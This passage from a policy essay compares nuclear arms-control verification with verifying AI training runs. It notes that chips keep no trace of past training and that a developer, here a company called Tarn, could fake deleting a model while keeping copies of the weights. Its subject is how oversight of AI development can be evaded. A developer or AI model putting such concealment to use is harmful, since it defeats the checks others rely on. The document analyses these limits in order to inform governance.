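The nuclear cases probably make one-sided proof look easier than it would be for AI. Seismometers in other countries can detect a bomb test and satellites can photograph a large radar, so the United States could check a good part of what Moscow said before anyone visited the sites. Rivals have much less independent evidence about a training run, particularly a small one.

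The inspectors in South Africa could also measure leftover uranium years after the plant had produced it. A chip keeps no comparable trace of a secret model it trained months earlier. If Tarn did not keep trustworthy records at the time, no later investigation could replace them, however open the company became. Melting down a bomb's uranium destroys the bomb, but deleting a model in front of inspectors would not prove that Tarn had given it up, because Tarn could have kept a copy of the weights on a few disks.

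The parties are different too. Bush and Gorbachev commanded the weapons they gave up. Anthropic and OpenAI control only their own models.

The nuclear powers also had more time. The treaty, with its new checks, took effect almost four and a half years after Americans set up their first seismometer in Kazakhstan. Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is at most about a year.
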